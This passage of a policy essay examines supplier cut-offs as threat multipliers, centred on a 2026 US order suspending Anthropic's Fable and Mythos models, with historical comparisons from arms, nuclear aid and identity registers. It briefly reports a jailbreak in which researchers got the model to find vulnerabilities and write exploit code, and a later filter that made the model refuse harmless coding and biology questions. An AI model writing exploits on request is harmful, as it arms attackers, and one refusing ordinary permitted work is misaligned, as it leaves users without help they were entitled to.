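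Lutnick cited national security, and Anthropic complained that his letter did not explain the specific concern. The company understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets past a model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later identified the source as a report by Amazon researchers, who had prompted Fable to find several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

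The letter relied on a legal power to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and on a rule against exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown considers the rule a plausible ground, given what the models could reportedly do, but finds no precedent for using it to control access by every foreigner in the world. A customer with employees in Canada sued to have the order set aside, arguing in part that the department had exceeded its powers.

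Anthropic objected that the jailbreak was narrow and the response disproportionate. It argued that recalling every model with a flaw of this size would stop nearly all new releases in the industry. It accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a statutory process with clear criteria. Anthropic later reported that every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. The company had an interest in that result, but if the result is correct, the order did little to keep this capability from hostile users.

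Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, reported that on 14 June a senior administration official blamed the controls on Anthropic's "recklessness" in dealing with the vulnerabilities. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to take Fable off the market voluntarily, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The company's customers had no warning, though the company itself had some if those requests came before the letter.

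Access returned in stages. On 26 June Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos. Those who regained access included more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to Bove. On 30 June Lutnick lifted the controls on both models, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to find and deal with security risks, to tell the government about malicious activity, and to contribute to standards for later models, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

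Foreign customers got back a slightly different product. Anthropic had added a filter that blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time, but also blocks more harmless requests during routine programming. Within days, users were complaining that Fable restricted more coding tasks and would not answer basic biology questions. The order therefore ended with a change to the service for customers everywhere, which Anthropic had negotiated with its own government. Anthropic announced the change rather than degrading the service secretly, but no foreign customer's government had a say in it.

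### How allies responded

The leaders of the G7, a group of seven wealthy democracies, met in Evian, France, from 15 to 17 June, while the order was in force. They discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would let chosen countries or companies use the most advanced American models (Stargardter, 2026, *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*). President Emmanuel Macron of France said nobody would buy American AI if they feared it could be shut off at any moment. He was glad that US officials took the models' dangers seriously, but called the order a "strictly nationalist" reaction (Newsday, 2026). Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney concluded that countries needed to "build out and diversify" (Chan, 2026, *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance*).

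Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access* describes another fear in Paris, that allies would be denied the models just when they needed better tools to protect their energy, water and health networks. A state can suffer this harm even if it has never used the model, because its defenders fall behind attackers who keep improving.

NATO leaders met in Ankara on 7 and 8 July, a week after the order ended. Stanciuc (2026), in *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit*, wrote beforehand that European allies were frustrated about access but that the official agenda would barely touch on it. *NATO After Ankara* (2026), from the Estonian defence institute ICDS, says that one of the Europeans' main aims was to avoid a public argument with the United States, and that they succeeded. Silence at the summit would therefore be a poor guide to how worried they were.

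On 16 July the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, sent American diplomats a cable telling them to push back against talk of a "kill switch", according to a Reuters report in the Jerusalem Post, *Marco Rubio tells US diplomats to push back*. They were to say that the government had no "magic button", and that pausing narrow uses of a technology or asking for 30 days of testing was not a kill switch. They were also to promote American AI as the best available and to describe building rivals from scratch as a waste of time and money.

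The 30 days refer to President Trump's executive order of 2 June, which set up voluntary testing before release. Rubio's description fits that order fairly well, but not the letter of 12 June, which the cable did not mention. That letter covered every use of two models by every foreigner. Christophe Grudler, a member of the European Parliament, concluded from the episode that the United States has a real kill switch and is willing to use it.

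### What the rules allow now

*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reported that Anthropic was meanwhile going ahead with plans to offer Mythos to 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries. In early July, the European Union was still negotiating for access and was using OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in the meantime.

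A foreign customer that switched from Anthropic to OpenAI would still have been exposed to US government decisions. In late June, OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to vetted partners because the US government asked it to.

In late June the EU joined Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to secure the supply of minerals and components for AI. The EU's most senior digital official, Roberto Viola, went to Washington to sign, and his main request was guaranteed access to advanced US chips and models. Reiners (2026) reports in *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears* that he came home without even an informal promise.

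In November the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, issued a rule on remote access. It covers advanced chips and servers, not models (BIS, 2026). Data centres now need a licence to use such chips if they provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The rule also requires licences for sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American-owned buyers. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the government filed the rule on 16 November and put it into force on 19 November. A recipient that moves its model home to escape a cut-off will still need chips, and a rule like this could, at three days' notice, stop it from buying more.

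### Whether "kill switch" fears are exaggerated

Nick Reiners, writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis, a Washington think tank, argues that Europeans misread the June order. In his view, the administration reacted hastily to an alleged jailbreak and used export controls because it had no other tool. If it had wanted to coerce its allies, it would have found a way that did less damage to its own most profitable companies.

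The details mostly support him. Lutnick asked no foreign government for anything. His conditions all concerned Anthropic's conduct, and he lifted the order once the company had met them. The order stopped Anthropic's own foreign employees from using the models, and in practice it also cut off American customers. Someone trying to put pressure on the French or Canadian government probably wouldn't have designed it that way.

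The strongest evidence on the other side is that American organisations regained access to Mythos first, while allied governments had to wait and negotiate. This shows that Washington put American needs first in an emergency, but not that it intended to extract concessions. Reiners himself believes that Washington wants its allies to be loyal to American technology while it keeps the right to exploit their dependence when convenient. He therefore disagrees with the Europeans more about what happened in June than about what could happen later.

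*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence institute RUSI, emphasises the United States' power to cut off users in allied countries from a leading model overnight. Aura Salla, a member of the European Parliament, similarly argued that Europe can't keep building on access that a foreign government can switch off. Neither point depends on why Lutnick signed the letter.

Singer's formula multiplies estimated capability by estimated hostile intent. The events of June should have raised everyone's estimate of American capability and left the estimate of hostile intent roughly where it was, so the threat of deliberate coercion still goes up. But if Reiners is right, a supplier may also cut off friendly states for reasons that have nothing to do with them. Good relations would then give little protection, and watching the alliance closely would give no warning. A recipient estimating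 the annual risk of a restriction has to add this kind of cut-off to the hostile kind.

Reiners's argument from cost is sound for a worldwide shutdown, which loses the company money and sends its customers to competitors, but it is weaker for a cut-off aimed at a single country. The June order became a worldwide shutdown only because Anthropic could not tell foreigners from Americans. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide for affected companies, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, recommends that they work out which foreign nationals can reach such models, directly or through other software. Once suppliers and customers have those records, a government can shut out one nationality with far less harm to everyone else.

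### Ukraine and the International Criminal Court

In two cases in 2025, the United States cut off a single user during a dispute. Both involved information services that the user relied on, though neither involved an AI model.

On 28 February 2025 President Trump and President Volodymyr Zelensky of Ukraine quarrelled on camera at the White House. The United States paused military aid to Ukraine on 3 March, and on 5 March the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, confirmed that it had also paused intelligence sharing. Two days later the US government cut off Ukraine's access to a programme, which it ran and paid for, that supplies commercial satellite pictures. Early headlines wrongly blamed Maxar, the American company that took many of the pictures. Maxar said its contracts with other customers were unaffected.

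The pause was coercion in the ordinary sense, and its motive is less disputed than in the Anthropic case. Ratcliffe linked the pause to doubts about Zelensky's commitment to peace, and Trump's envoy Keith Kellogg compared it to hitting a mule across the nose with a plank to get its attention. On 11 March, after talks in Saudi Arabia, Ukraine accepted an American proposal for a 30-day ceasefire, and the United States agreed to lift the pause immediately.

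It is harder to establish how much harm the pause did. Press accounts differed on whether Washington had withheld all intelligence or only what Ukraine needed for strikes inside Russia. During that week and just after it, Russian troops recaptured most of the territory Ukraine held in Russia's Kursk region, and some Ukrainian soldiers blamed the missing intelligence. But Ukraine had been losing ground there for months, and Russian drones were already attacking its main supply road. The pause may have contributed to deaths and hastened the retreat without being its main cause. Ukraine also still had its own drones and some European help, since France said it was still sharing intelligence.

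In February 2025 Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague, in response to the court's arrest warrants for Israeli leaders and its earlier investigation of Americans. The sanctions forbid US companies from providing him with services. In May the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email account and that he had moved to Proton, a Swiss provider.

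Many people have since cited this as proof that Microsoft switched off the court. Microsoft denies it and says it never stopped or suspended its services to the ICC. The company did refer to the "disconnection" of the sanctioned official, and said it had been in contact with the court throughout. So Khan apparently lost his account while the court kept its service, but it is unclear from the public statements whether Microsoft or the court's own staff disconnected him. Disconnecting one person under a sanctions law is much more limited than shutting down an institution. That difference matters a good deal to a government deciding whether to buy from Microsoft, though it may not matter much to someone under sanctions.

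| | Ukraine, March 2025 | ICC prosecutor, 2025 | Fable and Mythos, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who lost access | One government | One official | All foreign nationals, and in practice every customer |
| Apparent purpose | To press Ukraine towards peace talks | To punish the court's work on Israel and the United States | To close a suspected security gap |
| Length | About a week | As long as the sanctions last | 18 days |
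| Substitute | Own drones, European intelligence | Another email provider | Older models and other companies' models |

The two cut-offs with a political purpose were narrow and cost American companies little, which fits Reiners's claim that Washington has cheaper ways to coerce than a worldwide shutdown. That is little comfort to a recipient, because its contract is also narrow and its supplier's government could end it at little cost. Three cases, all from one country under one president, can't establish how often cut-offs happen, but they do show that a government's partner can lose a service within days of a dispute with it, even in the middle of a war.

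### When a cut-off multiplies a threat

The June suspension was an inconvenience for many of Fable's customers. A programmer, for example, could go back to Opus 4.8 the same evening and work a little more slowly. Switching would be harder for the recipient in the air-surveillance example, which has set its alert thresholds to suit one model. A substitute might miss more aircraft or raise more false alarms until engineers had tested it. Greenberg Traurig advises companies to check their validation procedures before moving work to another model and to look for software that calls the suspended model indirectly. A state that has not identified where it uses a model will discover some of those uses only when the model becomes unavailable.

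Even so, an outage mostly causes expense and delay unless it coincides with an attack, when it becomes dangerous. If one 18-day outage and the ten-day critical phase of one attack each fell at random within a ten-year contract, the chance of any overlap would be about 28 in 3,650, or 0.8%. The recipient could reasonably accept that risk.

Cut-offs may not happen at random. A supplier's government has most to gain from threatening withdrawal when its partner is at war, as Ukraine was. It may also want to stay out of the fighting, or need the computing capacity for its own forces. And an enemy already considering an attack can wait for an outage. In each of these cases the overlap becomes far more likely than 0.8%, so a useful estimate of the danger must cover when cut-offs happen as well as how often.

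How much the recipient loses during the overlap depends on what its staff can still do without the model. Suppose 200 radar and radio reports a day need an assessment, and the recipient goes 18 days without the model. Its former analysts could have assessed 160 a day by hand, leaving 720 unassessed over the whole period. The duty officers who remain can assess 40 a day, which leaves 2,880. In the first year of the contract, the recipient could perhaps call the analysts back. By the seventh, many will have other careers, and those who return will not know the neighbour's newer aircraft.

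An enemy can exploit the gap only if it knows about it. Anthropic announced the June shutdown within hours, and Ratcliffe confirmed the pause for Ukraine on television, so Moscow learned of the pause at about the same time as everyone else. If the recipient's contract is also public, a hostile neighbour can work out from the news that reports are piling up unread. The outage is a threat multiplier because it makes the neighbour more dangerous without making it more hostile.

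If the supplier secretly degrades the model instead of cutting it off, neither the recipient nor the neighbour knows about the gap, unless the supplier's government tells the neighbour. After an open cut-off, the duty officers know they have to watch the radar themselves and can ask other allies for help. If the model keeps running but misses one aircraft in seven instead of one in twenty, they have no reason to do either.

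## What recipients of arms and nuclear technology did after changing sides

A recipient that breaks with its supplier may lose updates and parts but keep a capability it can use for its own purposes. The danger depends largely on how long the technology keeps working without the supplier's help. The United States, Britain, France and Canada all supplied aircraft, ships, missiles or reactors to states whose aims later diverged from theirs. These cases provide decades of experience that nobody yet has with AI systems in the hands of former allies.

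### Iran's fighters and reactor

Under the Shah, Iran was one of America's closest partners in the Middle East. In 1974 it ordered 80 F-14 Tomcats, the US Navy's newest fighter, and 714 Phoenix missiles, which could hit an aircraft about 100 miles away. When revolutionaries overthrew the government in February 1979, Iran had received 79 of the aircraft and fewer than 300 of the missiles. The American technicians who had done much of the maintenance went home, and Washington stopped sending parts.

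Iran's F-14s fought until the war with Iraq ended in 1988, although many Western analysts had expected the fleet to be useless before long. In September 1980, nineteen months after the revolution, an Iranian F-14 reportedly shot down an Iraqi helicopter with its cannon, and six days later another used a Phoenix missile against an Iraqi fighter. The highest estimate is that the F-14s shot down about 160 Iraqi aircraft, though other estimates are much lower.

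Although the aircraft were very complicated, Iran kept them flying by stripping some to repair others, buying parts from smugglers and learning to make some parts itself. In 1984 the Pentagon estimated that Iran could field 15 to 20. In February 1985, after six years of embargo and more than four of war, 25 of them, nearly a third of the fleet, flew over Tehran in formation.

Pilots mattered as much as parts. Iran's new government had jailed or dismissed many of them as supporters of the Shah, and it released some when Iraq invaded. Jamshid Afshar, who had gone to the United States for pilot training in 1974, ended the war with five or six aerial victories.

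Iran used these aircraft mostly against Iraq rather than the United States, which had supplied them. But American crews in the Persian Gulf had to treat them as a possible threat. On 3 July 1988 the crew of the US cruiser *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for an F-14 and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. Officials also worried that Iran would pass an F-14 or a Phoenix to the Soviet Union, and nobody has established whether it did. In 2007 the US military, still fearing that F-14 parts would reach Iran, stopped selling surplus parts and began shredding its own retired aircraft. Israel said it had destroyed some of Iran's F-14s on the ground in June 2025. Iran still had F-14s in service in 2026, although probably few were fit to fly.

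The United States had also supplied a small research reactor in Tehran, which started up in 1967. It ran on about 5 kg of highly enriched uranium, which can also be used in a bomb, although a bomb would need several times as much. After the revolution, the United States sent no more fuel. Iran hired Argentina in 1987 to convert the reactor to uranium enriched to just under 20%, and Argentina delivered that fuel in the early 1990s. Around the same time, Iranian scientists secretly irradiated uranium in the reactor and separated a tiny amount of plutonium, as Iran later admitted to inspectors.

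By 2009 the Argentine fuel was running low. Talks on a replacement failed, and in February 2010 Iran began enriching uranium to nearly 20%, saying the reactor needed it. Enriching uranium to that level takes about nine tenths of the work needed to reach weapons grade. Iran had been building up its enrichment industry since the 1980s, so the American cut-off did not create it, but it did give Iran a civilian argument for taking a step much closer to a bomb.

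### Argentina in 1982

On 2 April 1982, Argentina's military government invaded the Falkland Islands, a British territory that Argentina claims. It was still buying weapons from Britain's allies at the time and, unlike Iran, had not changed sides.

Argentina's two most modern destroyers were British Type 42s. A British shipyard built *Hércules*, and an Argentine yard built *Santísima Trinidad* to the same design. *Santísima Trinidad* carried commandos to the Falklands for the invasion. Neither destroyer sank anything, but they let Argentine pilots practise against the type of ship that the British fleet relied on, with its Sea Dart missile, for air defence. The pilots learned to come in very low, where Sea Dart had difficulty hitting them.

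The French weapons did more damage. Argentina had ordered 14 Super Étendard aircraft and 14 air-launched Exocet anti-ship missiles, and France had delivered five of each. About eight pilots and forty technicians had gone to France in 1980 to prepare. President François Mitterrand imposed an embargo after the invasion, which also stopped a French team from coming to connect the missiles to the aircraft. Argentine technicians managed it themselves within weeks. (A second French team, already in the country, stayed there, and its leader later acknowledged having run tests on the launchers.)

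On 4 May two Super Étendards fired two Exocets, and one hit the destroyer *Sheffield*, killing 20 people. On 25 May two more aircraft set fire to the supply ship *Atlantic Conveyor*, killing 12 and destroying most of the heavy helicopters the British army was counting on. Argentina fired its last air-launched Exocet on 30 May and missed. Its engineers had taken ship-launched Exocets off a destroyer and mounted them on a trailer. On 12 June they fired one from the shore and hit the *Glamorgan*, killing 14.

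France was by then helping Britain. It gave the British technical details of the missile and the aircraft, let British pilots practise against French fighters, and held back Exocets that Peru had ordered, in case Peru passed them to Argentina. The embargo kept nine of the 14 air-launched missiles out of the war, but France could do nothing about the five Argentina already had. In a 2005 book, Mitterrand's psychoanalyst claimed that the president had given Britain secret codes to disable them. No known document supports this, and an Exocet hit a British ship two days before Argentina surrendered.

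France lifted its embargo that August and delivered the rest of the order. Britain kept its embargo longer. Unable to get British parts, the Argentine navy took them from *Santísima Trinidad* to keep its sister ship running, and the stripped ship sank at its moorings in 2013.

### Whether civil nuclear help leads to weapons

Iran and Argentina are remembered partly because those transfers went badly, so they are a poor guide to how often transfers go badly. Nuclear technology agreements provide a better estimate because suppliers have signed many of them and only a few recipients have sought a bomb.

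India is the usual example. Canada gave it a research reactor in the 1950s and the United States supplied heavy water for it, on the understanding that India would use both for peaceful purposes. Hundreds of Indian scientists trained abroad. India then lost a war to China in 1962, and China tested a bomb in 1964. On 18 May 1974 India set off a device made with plutonium from the Canadian reactor and called it a "peaceful nuclear explosion". Canada suspended its help within days. India had come to interpret "peaceful" differently from its suppliers once it had a reason to, even though it had not joined a rival bloc or had a revolution.

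To learn whether India was typical, the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann assembled data on more than 2,000 bilateral agreements on civil nuclear cooperation signed between 1950 and 2000. He first used the data to study why suppliers help. *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* found strong evidence that they choose recipients for strategic reasons, such as strengthening ties with states that are friendly at the time, and very little evidence that they mainly follow non-proliferation norms.

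In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) found that states that had received help under civil nuclear cooperation agreements were more likely to start a weapons programme and more likely to end up with a bomb. This held even for help that looks innocuous, such as training scientists or supplying a power reactor. He argues that civil help builds up knowledge and equipment that make a later bomb cheaper, so a state that comes under threat finds the bomb more tempting. The association was strongest for recipients that also faced security threats. The satellite software likewise added far more to the threat between enemies than between friends.

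Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues responded to Fuhrmann's article in the same journal with *Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2010), and Fuhrmann replied there. Matthew Kroenig's own research points to a narrower cause, the transfer of "sensitive" technology that produces bomb material directly. If Kroenig is right, suppliers can keep selling reactors and training engineers as long as they withhold a few dangerous items, whereas Fuhrmann's argument implies that the training also helps spread nuclear weapons. Cause and effect are hard to separate, because a government that already wants a bomb has good reason to sign civil agreements first.

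The most direct challenge came from *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller, 2017). Miller found that states that had nuclear power stations, or were building them, were not significantly more likely than other states to seek nuclear weapons, and those that did seek them were not significantly more likely to succeed. More than 15 countries have sought the bomb since the first power reactor opened. According to *Nuclear energy programs do not increase likelihood of proliferation, study finds* (2017), a summary of his research, only Argentina, Brazil, India, Iran and Pakistan started after launching an energy programme.

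Miller accepts that reactors make a bomb technically easier to build, but he argues that the political effects of an energy programme make one less likely. A state with such a programme buys from foreign firms, which gives intelligence agencies access to it, and they can also watch its visible sites and known scientists. Most of its plants are open to inspectors. The state also has more to lose, because sanctions can cripple its electricity supply as well as its weapons work if it is caught seeking a bomb.

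Fuhrmann's and Miller's findings conflict less than their titles suggest. Fuhrmann counted agreements of every kind, including those for research reactors like India's, while Miller counted power stations. There are also so few cases that a real effect could show up as "not significant". About fifteen weapons programmes began in the roughly 6,500 country-years between 1954 and 2000, which is a risk of about 0.25% a year for each country, or 2.5% over ten years. If civil nuclear help tripled the annual risk, to take a purely illustrative figure, the ten-year risk would rise to about 7%, and about 93 recipients in 100 would still not start a programme. Nuclear help could therefore add substantially to the danger even though most deals end well.

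The restraints that Miller describes were also weaker before India's 1974 nuclear test. The main suppliers formed a group to coordinate their export rules only in response to that test.

### How AI differs from aircraft and reactors

When the supplier hosts an AI model, it can cut off access if relations break down, leaving the recipient with only its own data, its staff and whatever output it has saved. Iran would have been in this position if its F-14s had needed a signal from Washington before each take-off. Hosting is the safest arrangement for the supplier, but it also leaves the recipient most exposed to a cut-off.

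Chips and copied models behave quite differently from arms and nuclear technology, and from each other. A recipient may have a copy of a model because the supplier delivered one, because someone stole it, or because the model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download its trained parameters and run it.

| | F-14s and Exocets | AI chips in the recipient's country | A copy of a model |
|---|---|---|---|
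| Need for parts or updates | High; shortages ground aircraft over years | Moderate; failed parts need replacing | None to keep running, some to stay current |
| Copying | Very hard | Very hard | Takes hours |
| Ageing | Wear, and better enemy weapons | Wear, and much better new chips | No wear, but its knowledge dates |
| New uses | Months of engineering | Immediate, since a chip runs any software | Days or weeks of retraining |
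| Trained staff | Scarce, often trained by the supplier | Needed, but available elsewhere | A small team is enough |

AI models differ most from arms in how easily they can be copied. France could count the missiles it had delivered and withhold the other nine. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which an ordinary one-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in a little over two hours. The recipient can keep its copy and give another to a new ally, something that was only feared with the F-14, and the supplier has no way to learn how many copies exist.

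A copied model becomes less useful over time, because it won't recognize aircraft that entered service after its training and opponents can study it for as long as they like. But the recipient can retrain it on new pictures or remove its safeguards with far less effort than Argentina's engineers needed to move a missile from a ship to a trailer. Retraining takes computing power, so a recipient with plenty of chips gets more out of each copy.

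Chips are more like the fighters. Suppose 5% of them fail each year and the recipient cannot buy replacements. After five years 77% still work, and after ten years 60%. The recipient can strip broken servers for parts, as Iran did with aircraft. It loses more by falling behind its rivals. If new chips double in performance every two years, then after six years without new ones, each of the recipient's chips has an eighth of the performance of those its rivals can buy. But the recipient can still run the models it has, and a military system that identifies vehicles does not need the newest chips.

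The nuclear comparison also fails because AI has no equivalent of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which a bomb requires and which inspectors can weigh and check against records. A data centre is as visible as a reactor, but it looks the same from outside whether it is serving hospitals or sorting military targets, so Miller's argument about detection applies only in part. His argument about sanctions applies better, because a country that has built its economy around imported chips would lose a lot if sanctioned.

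### American chips in the Gulf

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia are buying enough American chips to make these questions practical. In May 2025 the American and Emirati presidents unveiled plans for G42, an AI company backed by the Abu Dhabi government, to build an AI campus in Abu Dhabi that will eventually draw 5 gigawatts of power. Lennart Heim, then at RAND, estimated in The National (2025) that the campus could support up to 2.5 million of Nvidia's B200 chips, more than any other major AI project announced by then.

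Washington worries that American chips in the UAE could end up serving Chinese interests. Someone could smuggle them out, a Chinese company could rent them remotely, or the UAE itself could one day move closer to Beijing with the campus on its soil. The UAE's ties to China had already limited its access to American chips under President Biden, according to KSL's *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China*.

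David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, thought smuggling would be easy to prevent. He said in an article in The National (2025) that AI hardware is "not like diamonds smuggled in a briefcase", and proposed a security agreement with checks. He was probably right that a rack of servers weighing more than a tonne is hard to smuggle. But his remark does not cover remote use, in which the hardware stays where it is, or a government that changes its mind.

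The 2025 agreements covered more than the number of servers. The Commerce Department announced in *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) that American companies would operate the data centres and that the two governments would strengthen checks on customers. The computing power is for large American cloud companies and approved providers. The UAE also promised to align its security rules with America's and to finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those in the UAE. The department's *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* provided for a joint working group to start within 30 days.

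On 19 November 2025 (Pietsch, 2025, *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*), the US government let G42 and the Saudi state-backed company Humain each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. In its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, the Commerce Department made this conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" but did not list them. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026), which favours the exports, called on the department to publish the requirements. Until it does, outsiders cannot judge whether the conditions would still hold if the US fell out with either country.

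In July 2026 Washington loosened its export rules to let UAE government agencies, G42, its affiliate Core42 and eight American companies import advanced chips into the UAE without individual licences. The Commerce Department justified the change by citing the UAE's investments, its export controls and its help against Iran, including during Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign of 2026 (*Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, Federal Register, 2026). In *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, Freifeld (2026) also described the UAE as increasingly important to American strategy towards Iran. These are good reasons to trust the UAE this year, but Washington had comparable reasons for selling F-14s to the Shah, whose government fell five years after the order.

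The July rule's approval for G42 and Core42 lapses on 6 April 2027 unless the department extends it, whereas the F-14 contract had no end date. The companies can avoid having to reapply by becoming "U.S. companies". Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) points out that the rule doesn't define this phrase. If it means American ownership or control, it would restrict G42 more than any promise about customers. But the chips would still be in the UAE, where a hostile government could seize them or a neighbour could bomb them.

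The November 2026 rule on data centres that serve Chinese companies dealt next with remote use. Under the rule, an owner may need a licence even if it takes on such customers long after the chips arrive. Morrison Foerster put the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance", or about 760 of Nvidia's older H100 chips, a small fraction of what G42 may buy. Data centres already serving Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". That penalty shows that American power over installed chips comes from control of future deliveries. The same rule removed the export-control category for the weights of AI models, which are much easier to copy than chips.

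### Whether supply binds the recipient

Supporters of the exports argue that this dependence on the next delivery keeps the recipient loyal. The New Lines Institute, a Washington think tank, cites G42's decision to get rid of its Chinese hardware as evidence that the UAE will meet American security demands. It suggests tying the volume of exports to how well the UAE prevents diversion. The argument resembles Miller's argument about sanctions on states with reactors.

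G42 made that decision when it had few advanced American chips and wanted many more. The supplier may have less leverage once the campus is full. Iran's F-14 fleet shrank for lack of parts, which suggests that some leverage would remain, especially since AI chips become outdated faster than aircraft do. But that leverage also depends on the buyer having no other seller to turn to. A policy brief from Harvard's Belfer Center, based on Miller's article, warns that the United States lost influence over nuclear recipients as its share of the reactor market declined. If Chinese chips become good enough, the UAE could buy replacements from China, much as Iran turned to Argentina for reactor fuel.

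Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, left the company in November 2026. *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk* (Hancock, 2026) quotes Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, who considers the Gulf's relationship with Nvidia solid because the deals rest on agreements between governments. But Hancock also reports that the upheaval gave members of Congress a new argument for tighter chip controls, and that Gulf governments feared slower approvals, though they had done nothing to cause either problem.

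Leverage works only if the recipient believes that good behaviour will keep the chips coming. If a scandal in California or a vote in Washington can stop shipments anyway, the UAE has a reason to keep a Chinese supplier in reserve, and American officials would take that as a sign that the UAE is changing sides.

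## What happens to identity databases and face recognition when a government falls

A supplier has some leverage over a former ally that needs aircraft parts or will need new chips for its data centres, but it has almost no control over a database of names, addresses and fingerprints, which anyone who controls the server or has a copy can keep using. When an identity system changes hands, the danger falls first on the people enrolled in it rather than on the supplier or recipient, and those people often had little choice about enrolling.

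An identity record can protect someone under one government and endanger them under the next. For example, a payroll record that gets a soldier paid may get him killed after the government falls. He can move house, change his phone number and burn his papers, but he can't change his fingerprints or irises, so anyone who has them on file can check his identity for the rest of his life.

### The Dutch population register

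Dutch municipalities had kept registers of their residents since 1850. From 1938 each resident had a separate card, and the law required people to report changes such as a new address. The cards also showed who belonged to a Jewish congregation, which became dangerous when Germany occupied the country in May 1940.

*Het belang van Jodenregistratie voor de vernietiging van joden* (Tammes, 2009) describes how the occupiers used these registers. They first planned to copy a list of Jews from the municipal cards. Lentz, the Dutch official who supervised the registers, objected that the cards recorded religious membership, while the Germans defined Jews by their grandparents, and that tracing everyone's descent would take years. So in January 1941 the occupiers ordered everyone with at least one Jewish grandparent to report to their mayor and fill in a form. About 160,000 people did. Very few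 stayed away, partly because the existing registers led many to assume that the authorities could easily find the information in their own files.

Officials then marked the cards of people they classed as Jews with a "J" and a small clip, and kept their addresses up to date. The new identity card, which everyone had to carry from the summer of 1941, showed the same classification. When the deportations began in July 1942, most Jews either received a summons at their registered address or were there when police came for them.

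About 74% of the 140,000 Jews in the Netherlands died, compared with 38% of the 66,000 in Belgium and 25% of the 320,000 in France, according to Griffioen and Zeller in *The Netherlands*. Historians disagree about how much of this difference the register explains. The historian J. C. H. Blom, as summarised in *The Holocaust in the Netherlands and the Rate of Jewish Survival* (Croes, 2006), gave most weight to the efficient Dutch bureaucracy, especially its nearly complete registration and hard-to-forge identity cards. Griffioen and Zeller give more weight to the German police, who had sole control of the deportations in the Netherlands and used deception, such as tens of thousands of temporary exemptions that were later withdrawn. They also point to how early people went into hiding. In Belgium, violent raids quickly drove people to hide, while Dutch networks for hiding people developed only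 after the strikes of spring 1943, when most of the victims had already been deported.

Tammes compared 21 occupied or collaborating territories to test whether the Germans needed registration to kill most of a territory's Jews. Four of the territories had no registration. In Denmark, more than 90% of Jews survived, but in the other three, more than 90% died. In eastern Europe, the killers found their victims because many lived in Jewish neighbourhoods, and because local police and residents pointed them out. Among the territories that registered Jews before deporting them, the death rate ranged from 18% in Bulgaria to 92% in Kavala, in Bulgarian-occupied Greece. One survivor from that region called the registration there superfluous because everyone knew who was Jewish.

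He then compared Dutch municipalities. All of them cooperated with the registration, but among the 122 with at least 25 Jewish residents, survival rates ranged from under 10% to over 75%. Zeeland, where officials had started making lists before they were ordered to, had the highest survival rate of any province. Croes, who worked with Tammes on the municipal data, found that survival was lower where more of the local policemen were pro-German.

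These results refute the idea that registration doomed people, but they can't show that it did no harm. Every Dutch municipality registered its Jews, so a comparison between municipalities would not reveal whether registration lowered survival everywhere. The comparison between territories mixes deportations from western Europe, where police went from address to address, with mass shootings in the east, where the killers needed no card index. Tammes himself thinks registration partly explains the high Dutch death rate. He distinguishes between being visible in a file and being findable in person. In Rome in 1943, the SS had lists of names and a map, but rumours of the raid had already led many Jews to leave or hide. The Dutch register was a threat multiplier in that it made a hostile police force much more effective, as long as people were still at their registered addresses.

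### What the Taliban inherited

The historian Jacques Presser said the Dutch registration form described a person completely except for a fingerprint and a portrait. The records that Afghanistan's government and its foreign backers built after 2001 often included both, as well as iris scans.

US forces began collecting biometrics in earnest in Afghanistan in 2006, according to the National Security Archive (2021), a research institute in Washington. They wanted to identify insurgents, for example by matching fingerprints to earlier bomb attacks. They enrolled detainees, with or without their consent, and villagers who volunteered. They also enrolled Afghans who worked for them, so that guards could check who was entering a base. The database could therefore be used to identify people who had worked for US forces as well as suspected insurgents.

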